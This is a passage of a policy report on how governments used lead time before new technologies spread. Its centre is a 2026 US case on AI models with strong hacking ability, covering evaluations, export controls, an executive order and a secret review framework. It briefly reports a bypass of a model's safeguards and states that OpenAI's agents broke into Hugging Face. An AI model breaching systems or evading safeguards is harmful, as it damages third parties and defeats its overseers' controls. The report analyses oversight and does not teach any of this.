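Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't make developers liable for harm in the way SB 1047 would have. The veto set California back a year, but the state then got a law the governor would sign. Much of that law requires developers to disclose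 information, which a government needs whatever it decides later.

Some federal politicians have tried to preempt such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Supporters reasonably worry that companies cannot follow fifty different rulebooks. But when Texas overrode Austin's ridesharing rule, it replaced it with a state rule, whereas the House provision would have blocked most state AI laws before Congress had written any of its own.

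### Whether Europe's early start helped

| Government | Measure | In effect | Time after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures | August 2023 | 8.5 months |
| United States | Executive order | October 2023 | 11 months |
| EU | Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 months |
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 months |

One could conclude that the EU wasted its early start by regulating the wrong thing. The 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models, and ministers spent much of the next two years arguing over lists of uses. China and the United States started later or with narrower aims, but both had measures in place first. Even some of what the proposal did cover does not yet apply, though its limits on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025.

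Having an AI bill already under way probably saved the EU between eighteen months and three years. That bill came into force in August 2024. For a new one, the Commission would first have had to write a proposal, which took it fourteen months after its white paper on AI in February 2020. The Digital Services Act, a large and fairly quick EU law, came into force 23 months after it was proposed. At those speeds, a new bill on language models begun in January 2023 would have come into force around February 2026. If it had taken 39 months after the proposal, as the AI Act did, it would have come into force in mid-2027. The EU can move faster under pressure, as it did when it passed the 2026 amendments in eight months, but those mostly changed dates.

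The American order shows that a government can act within a year without passing a bill, but also that such a response may not survive an election. The EU's rules took longer to put in place and are much harder to cancel, which is an advantage only if they are good.

The early bill helped, although as much by luck as by foresight. The Commission could have done better in 2021, when GPT-3 was already reason enough to include a short clause empowering it to set duties for general-purpose models later, similar to the one Britain's Parliament passed for mitochondrial donation in 2008.

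Many companies complain instead that the Act came too early and is too burdensome. More than 150 European executives signed an open letter against Parliament's draft in June 2023, and in July 2025 a group that included ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause. They were largely right about the high-risk rules. In the amending regulation, the EU acknowledged "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and companies could hardly prepare for August 2026 when the standards explaining how to comply did not exist. The EU's mistake was to set a deadline for companies before its own institutions were ready. The FAA's 2015 drone deadline had the same flaw.

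The complaint is weaker against the rules on models. A company that spends tens of millions of euros on a training run can afford to document it, and most businesses that adapt someone else's model take on no new duties as model providers. Thierer would cite products that never reached Europe, and some did arrive late, but two delays in 2024 are not good evidence against the AI Act. Meta delayed its AI assistant there after a privacy regulator intervened, and Apple blamed competition law when it held back its AI features. Postponing the rules also hurts people who rarely campaign publicly. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by software must rely on Europe's older discrimination and data-protection laws.

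## AI hacking ability and the US response in 2026

European lawmakers had about two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT to decide how to treat general-purpose models. In 2026 the US government had 63 days between the announcement of an AI model with exceptional hacking ability and the public release of a model of the same class. British officials had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and American officials had run dozens of tests on advanced models. But the White House had no plan. It wrote one while companies kept releasing models, and when a release alarmed it in June, it resorted to using an export-control law in a way no administration had before.

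### What officials could already see

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a vulnerability, a mistake in the software that lets an outsider misuse it. The attacker then needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of the mistake. AI models had been getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for some time.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the first to measure AI hacking ability over several years. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

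AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures this progress by the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as the estimated time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. The estimate relies on a small number of models and very few long tasks, but leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, an American non-profit, imply a similar rate for general software tasks.

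The February estimate was internal, so American officials may not have seen it at the time. They had their own evidence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed institute that President Biden had set up inside NIST. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could measure abilities that the safeguards would normally block.

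OpenAI and Anthropic already took part in this programme, and on 5 May CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. A more specific warning had come in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes that model as a notable jump in hacking ability, after a year in which other models had already shown sophisticated skills.

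Officials could therefore see the direction of progress but not when it would become dangerous. The research group Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, arrived about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The model came in April 2026, when an official extending the trend would have expected one like it around November.

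### Sixty-three days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed, to vetted organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | 0 |
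| 21 April | Axios reports that the cyber agency CISA has no access | 14 |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more companies | 28 |
| 21 May | President Trump postpones an executive order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5; CISA gets Mythos Preview at about this time | 63 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls | 66 |
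| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts them | 84 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the review framework, which the White House says it met | 116 |

The lead time was 63 days if counted to the public release on 9 June, and the framework came 53 days after that release. These counts are less exact than they look. The public already had some of the ability before June through OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI put two to three months ahead of the trend, but even after the release, Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from its most dangerous skills. Anthropic also runs the model on its own servers, so it could withdraw the model within days, as it did on 12 June, while Uber's 80,000 cars in New York were much harder to remove.

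The adaptation buffer, Toner's term for the time until an ability is widely available, may therefore have lasted longer than 63 days. For policy purposes, 9 June is still the better end date, because after that the government was arguing about a product that people already had.

### Project Glasswing and the flaws it found

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start on finding and repairing the flaws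 attackers would look for.

AISI's tests suggest that the company had good reason to worry. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation that no model had completed. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, and that nobody yet knew how it would do against well-defended ones.

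The partners found many flaws. Anthropic's early examples included a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. By early June the model had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to company figures in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations reported publicly was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

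It is less clear whether Glasswing's partners needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws. Glasswing paid for a huge amount of searching, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The start-up AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

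This makes the government's position worse, because it means the useful lead time began earlier. If models from 2025 could already find many of the flaws, agencies could have started searching their own systems before Mythos was publicly known.

### The NSA, CISA and the rest of the government

Some parts of the government got Mythos Preview early. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified systems, was using it by 21 April, Axios reported that day. The NSA was doing so even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over the safeguards the company wanted in its military contracts. CAISI was reportedly testing the model too.

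The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks, banks, power plants and water systems, so it had the most obvious use for a tool that finds flaws in other people's software. Anthropic had briefed the agency in April on what the model could do, so CISA's lack of access was not due to ignorance of the model's abilities.

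CISA was poorly placed to push for access or use it. It had lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. Its chief AI officer had left that year, and it had not replaced her. For the next fiscal year, Trump proposed cutting up to $707 million more and up to 766 jobs, about another quarter of the staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* quotes a source who traced the president's dislike of CISA to its former director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. In 2026 the agency had only an acting director, who sat in on early White House calls about Mythos but, according to one source, had little influence.

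In May, CISA told its employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people, a sign that the cuts might be reversed. Some experts doubt how well the agency protected infrastructure before the cuts. Those doubts are a reason to fix CISA or give its job to someone else, but the administration had done neither by the time it needed the capacity.

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 9 June, two months after the announcement and about when the public got Fable 5. The White House cyber office had still not decided how the agency should use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

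Other civilian departments had similar trouble. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* reports that several chief information officers, who run departments' computer systems, had either no access or no instructions. One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. In early May the company briefed the officials itself. Another source was less critical, saying that the White House office had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that a department would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it.

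A list of vulnerabilities protects nobody until people confirm and fix them, so CISA's staff shortage probably hurt the country more than its lack of a login. The administration could not have rebuilt the agency in 63 days, but it had made most of the cuts before that period began.

### The executive order

The White House spent most of April and May arguing about an executive order. Officials considered making government review of new models compulsory, then dropped the idea. Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on 21 May but called off the signing that day. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his worry that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed it on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement.

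The order's text changed little during the twelve-day postponement. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR finds two notable differences. Under the signed order, the government would get up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90, and the agencies writing the rules would have to consult the Commerce Department. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had objected in person to the 90 days and said 30 would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

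Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set two main deadlines. Within 30 days, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would work together to find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, and CISA had to issue instructions for defending civilian networks. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to produce a review process.

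1. The agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether its model crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

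Every step requires the developer's consent, and the order bars interpreting these steps as authority for a compulsory licence. Senator Josh Hawley and several advocacy groups welcomed the order and asked Congress to make the reviews mandatory.

Shortening the review was defensible. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a 90-day hold lasts more than 60 per cent of the doubling period, while a 30-day hold lasts about a fifth of it. A hold also delays defenders along with everyone else, while foreign developers continue their work.

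The order's weakness is that it does not specify what the government would do with the 30 days. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Insurance Journal that officials cannot act directly on early access to a model, as they can on a report of a particular flaw. CAISI, which had the most experience testing unreleased models for the government, got only a consulting role through its parent agency, while the NSA was put in charge of deciding which models the order covered. The review process was not due until 1 August, too late for Fable 5, which Anthropic released a week after Trump signed the order.

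### Export controls as an emergency brake

On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious this was.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export, so it did not have to write a general rule or wait for Congress. The restriction covered foreigners everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

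The legal basis was thin. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it found no precedent for extending such a rule to every foreigner.

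A second difficulty was that Anthropic's customers never receive the model and only send it requests over the internet. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the letter.

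On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to take further steps against misuse. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* notes that the NSA was among those affected. The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but for two weeks or more it also disrupted American defenders' use of the tool.

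The intervention worked in the sense that Commerce acted within three days, the company added protections, and the product came back in 18 days. If the government had waited for a statute, it would have had no power to act. But such a blunt power can delay a model for reasons outsiders cannot check, and it also influenced companies that had received no letter. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners. It said that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. The public launch came on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

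The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order's promise not to create a licence lasted ten days. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that one president now decides, without a statute or published standards, which models are released and who gets them first. Trump's officials were already fighting Anthropic in court over its military contracts, so the company and its rivals had reason to wonder which dispute the letter was about. Published criteria would also have helped the administration answer that suspicion.

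### The framework nobody can read

The White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to publish it. On 4 August officials went through it privately with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

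Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it covers only closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, and only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, which would involve several officials from different agencies, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft in July, and according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the White House accepted their request that developers stay free to compare versions of a model during development.

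Some secrecy is sensible because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers choose and improve their tools, and the executive order classifies the testing process for that reason. But the order doesn't require officials to hide who decides, how a company can appeal, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked for its standards, structure and operating details. The 28 signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, also warned that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

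Five Democratic senators also complained in writing on 3 August of an "unpredictable approach", and asked how officials would classify models and what a developer could do about an adverse decision (Fortune, 2026). In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law to get the White House framework for testing AI models and the legal reasoning behind it, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). On 10 September *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration still had not released the framework.

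The administration then turned to a separate and even looser arrangement. At the end of September, after meeting Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its main elements are internal controls on what models can do, outside audits, and a board committee to review each company's progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

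The new commitments were partly a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The June order would have done little about this, because the attack started with the developer's own agents. The order lets officials look at a model before its developer shares it with partners, so that they can judge what outsiders might do with it.

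By October critics had turned from the secrecy to the order's design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. NIST's encryption competition, by contrast, relied on outsiders to find flaws. The paper also finds that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or small bank cannot tell whether it qualifies.

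### A quick reaction after slow preparation

The US response was fast by government standards. Trump signed an order 56 days after the Mythos announcement, while Biden's order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT and the FAA took 31 months to grant its first drone exemptions. Officials also finished the framework by its deadline, while the FAA rarely met its deadlines. Mythos came months ahead of the trend, so even attentive officials had some excuse for not expecting it so soon.

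The excuse explains why the administration got the date wrong, but not much else. An administration that expected such a model in November 2026 would still have wanted an agency able to help hospitals and utilities, a legal power suited to AI models and a decision about who would test them. In the year before Mythos, it cut CISA's staff by a third and did not finish creating the legal power or deciding who would do the testing. If Trump had signed the same order on the day Mythos was announced, its 60-day deadline would have fallen on 6 June, three days before Fable 5 came out. An order takes more than a day to draft, but officials who began in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, would have had about four months before Fable 5's release.

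Britain shows that preparation was possible. Its institute had tracked AI hacking ability since 2023 and had access to Mythos Preview before deployment. Testing is voluntary in Britain too, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider the government's role more institutionalised there than under the American order (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The United States had the beginnings of a similar system in CAISI, which had carried out 40 evaluations, and could have built on it sooner.

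There is a fair argument against an early licensing regime, since a rule written in 2025 might have aimed at the wrong danger, as a law against GPT-2 would have. But the government could have kept CISA staffed and settled which agency tests models without restricting anyone, and both steps would have been useful whichever company first built a model with this hacking ability. By the test used in the other cases, the government squandered the time before 7 April more clearly than the 63 days after it.

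The known harm so far is modest. Defenders lost a tool for up to 18 days, OpenAI delayed its public launch by about two weeks, and companies still don't know the rules. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a catastrophe, though the government can't rely on the same luck again. The greater danger comes from models that nobody can withdraw. Nextgov/FCW reported in June that Chinese open models were beginning to match the hacking abilities of the leading American ones, and the framework doesn't cover open models. The government can't get these models withdrawn by sending a letter, so its remaining protection is to get software flaws repaired before attackers exploit them, which CISA would normally coordinate.

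## Legal defaults, jurisdiction and institutional capacity compared

CISA's lack of staff was one of several weaknesses that slowed governments in the seven cases, and some of the others were in the law. Dates differ between countries, so the table covers one government for each technology.

| Case | Demonstration | Mass rollout | First binding rule | Legal default | Responsible body | Interval used? |
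|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridesharing, California | 2012 | About 2015 | September 2013 | Forbidden on paper, allowed in practice | State utilities commission | For passenger safety, but not for congestion or drivers' rights |
| Drones, United States | 1980s in Japan; 2013 for cheap camera drones | 2015–16 | December 2015 (registry); August 2016 (commercial flights) | Commercial flights forbidden, hobby flights allowed | FAA | Mostly not |
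| Embryo research, Britain | 1978 | None; few laboratories | November 1990 | Allowed until the 1990 Act, then forbidden without a licence | None, then the HFEA | Yes |
| Police facial recognition, United States | 2010 | By 2016 | May 2019 (San Francisco only) | Allowed | None nationally | No |
| Encryption, United States | 1994 | No capable quantum computer yet | November 2022 (inventories) | Does not apply | NIST for standards, each agency for its own systems | For standards, but not for migration |
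| Language models, EU | May 2020 | 2023 | August 2025 | Allowed | European Commission | Partly |
| AI hacking ability, United States | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 (export controls) | Allowed | Split between Commerce, Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Barely, before April |

### What the legal default changes

California took thirteen months to write rules for ridesharing, which it allowed in practice, while the FAA took four and a half years to write them for small commercial drones, which it had grounded. These dates don't support the idea that complaints from companies waiting for permission lead governments to write rules sooner for activities they forbid.

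The legal default is a better guide to how much a late rule can still change, as New York's for-hire cars and the grounded commercial drones showed.

If governments could decide instantly, the default would make no difference. It matters because deciding takes time. Let $b$ be the yearly benefit of an activity, $h$ its yearly harm and $T$ the number of years a government takes to decide. If the law forbids something worth having, the delay costs

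$$(b-h)\,T.$$

If the law allows something that does more harm than good, the delay costs

$$(h-b)\,T + E,$$

where $E$ is the extra expense of changing an industry that has settled in. A ban has a milder version of this cost, since companies can take their work elsewhere, as Amazon did when it tested delivery drones abroad. But Amazon could bring its drones back once the rules changed, while New York could not easily put its drivers out of work.

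The two kinds of delay also hurt different people. Drone companies knew the FAA's slowness was costing them money, and by 2013 their trade association had estimated how much. People stuck in San Francisco traffic could not tell how much of it Uber caused, and researchers did not publish a good estimate until 2019. A ban therefore gives the people hurt by delay a reason to press for rules, while permission lets the new company keep growing and harming people who may not notice.

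British embryo research fits this pattern even though it was legal without a licence until 1990. Enoch Powell's bill had come close to banning the research, and that threat led scientists to press for a regulator, much as a ban would have. Once the 1990 Act required a licence, scientists with new techniques had to go to the regulator.

A legal default matters only if an official or a court will act on it, because a ban restrains only people who expect it to be enforced. China's ban did not stop He Jiankui, and California let ridesharing companies keep operating after ordering them to stop.

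### Germany, Illinois and encryption

Germany and the United States had similar taxi laws, and UberPop broke them in much the same way as UberX did in California. The outcomes differed because judges decided the question in Germany, while a commission that could change its mind decided it in California. After the German ban, the delay hurt Uber and its would-be passengers, as expected from the argument about defaults. Germany did not create a licence for app-based shared rides until 2021, seven years after UberPop arrived.

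The Illinois biometric law is a different kind of exception. Scanning faces and fingerprints was already legal in 2008, so companies did not need a rule and could have gained from delay, yet the legislature passed the law unanimously. Hardly any company in the state depended on the technology yet, so $E$ was close to zero. A legislature that acts at that point can choose almost any reasonable rule with little opposition.

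Germany and Illinois both let a person or business with a grievance go to court without waiting for an agency to act, a feature the table omits. Texas's biometric law was otherwise similar but did not allow private suits, and its slow start suggests that the right to sue did more to make the rules effective than the choice between permission and prohibition. That right also burdens businesses, as Illinois employers found when their staff sued them.

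Legal defaults do not help explain the encryption case. A licensing requirement would not stop a foreign intelligence service from decrypting stolen files, and the US government mostly had to change its own machines. It mattered more that NIST had a clear job and that nobody was clearly in charge of the migration.

The default also matters less when a company keeps its product on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. $E$ is small in that case and very large when anyone can download a model's weights.

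### How long a rule takes

US agencies usually make a binding rule by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments and then issuing a final version with reasons. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined how the growing list of required analyses affects this process. The rules it covered took about four years on average, and one Food and Drug Administration rule took 13, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*.

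Estimates of how long US federal rulemaking takes vary widely. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, covers more than 20 years of economically significant rules, broadly those with effects of at least $100 million a year. It gives an average of 2.4 years, but 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in 2016. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years over such rules. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days and reports that 46.3 per cent of rules took less than a year.

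Public Citizen and Cato disagree about policy, but their numbers conflict less than they seem to. Public Citizen counts from when a rule first appears in the government's published agenda, while Cato counts from when the agency publishes a proposal. For drones, most of the delay came between those two points.

| FAA rule | Before the proposal | From proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 (small commercial drones) | 36 months | 16 months |
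| Remote ID | 41 months | About 12 months |
| Part 108 (beyond the operator's sight) | About 4 years | 16 months, and still pending |

Once the FAA had a proposal, it worked at close to the federal median of about 13 months reported by Cato. Most of the lead time had already passed while officials were deciding what to propose and outsiders could see little of their work. Statistics that begin with the proposal leave out that period.

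The FAA already had a long record of slow rulemaking when Congress gave it the drone deadline. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) reviewed 76 of the agency's significant rules and noted that reports had been documenting its delays for 40 years.

### Whether procedure is to blame

Many scholars of administrative law blame procedure for these delays. Their argument, known as the ossification thesis, is that agencies must now analyse so much, clear so many reviews and prepare for so many lawsuits that they struggle to issue rules at all. If they are right, a government that wants faster rules should remove some of these steps.

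The evidence for the ossification thesis is weaker than its popularity suggests. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, measured how many rules federal agencies issued between 1950 and 1990 and how quickly, and found little sign of a serious or widespread problem. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar conclusion. It also found that procedural constraints may speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

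Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that one can judge speed only against a standard, and suggests using the deadlines Congress writes into law, which agencies rarely meet. He also points to the many specialists who know particular agencies well and think ossification does serious damage.

Both sides could be right about different rules. A count of all rules includes many routine ones and omits any rule that an agency never began because the work looked too daunting. The FAA missed nearly all of its drone deadlines, which supports Pierce, but procedure was only one cause, alongside short staffing, the privacy dispute and missing technology. Still, the hobbyist registry showed how much time an agency can save by skipping the comment stage.

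Politics affects speed too. *A Race for the Regs* used federal data from 1997 to 2014 and found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when the law also set a deadline. Congressional deadlines work less well when officials do not fear the Congress that set them. Control was divided throughout the four and a half years that Part 107 took.

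### After the Office of Technology Assessment

Some writers trace American slowness to Congress's loss of its own adviser on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from the early 1970s until 1995. It had about 140 permanent staff, cost around $22 million a year in its last years and published some 750 studies. These usually set out several options for legislators and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. The Republican majority that took over in 1995 stopped the office's funding as part of a promise to cut Congress's own budget. Critics also complained that its studies took too long, often arriving after the relevant vote.

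No single body took over the work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, mostly from published research. The National Academies write reports when someone commissions them. GAO tried out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

The OTA's closure explains less than its critics think. GAO's first trial assessment, in 2002, examined the use of biometrics at the border, including facial recognition, and by 2008 its auditors had listed the main obstacles to drones. Congress had both reports years before it needed them. It had also ignored good advice while the OTA existed. The office published a long study of infertility treatment in 1988, and Congress responded in 1992 with a law that made clinics report their success rates but created no regulator like Britain's HFEA.

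A better argument for the OTA is that it set out policy options. Congress still has no worked-out alternative to its yearly ban on editing embryos for pregnancy. If an office had laid out three or four possible laws, Congress would not have had to pass any of them, but there would be less work to do once members wanted to change the law.

### The AI institutes in Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI are the nearest thing Britain and the United States have to early-warning offices for AI, and they differ greatly in size. CAISI was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but this report uses the older name to avoid confusion.

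| | AISI, Britain | CAISI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year planned to 2029–30 | $10 million for fiscal year 2026 |
| More money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $28 million requested for fiscal year 2027 |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Federal scales, with a ceiling of about $250,000 |
| Head | Interim director | Acting director |

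The figure for the British budget comes from DSIT (2025), the science ministry, and the figure for the extra money from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the American agreement, which allows "up to" $10 million. NIST's budget office counts $11 million, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives details of the request for $28 million. The same request would cut overall funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

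How much money a testing body needs is partly a matter of judgment. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill on the centre, put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of total government spending to testing as Britain does, but that comparison is not very useful because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

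The gap between AISI and CAISI has less to do with pay than with how many people each can afford. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. It gets around civil-service pay scales by adding a technical allowance, which makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 salary at its top grade, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). IFP's estimate for CAISI assumes a salary of $195,200, which is about the same. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay is a fraction of what industry offers and that hiring is slow. The point about pay applies to Britain too.

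CAISI has still done a lot with few resources, including 40 evaluations. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 models, but a count of models can't be compared directly with a count of evaluations.

The weakness of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is that nobody can count on it lasting in the same form. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next one left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. By late June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had written to the White House to ask about reports of an order to stop publishing test findings. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to two of the president's advisers. The centre has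 no statute of its own, though a House committee approved a bill in June to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

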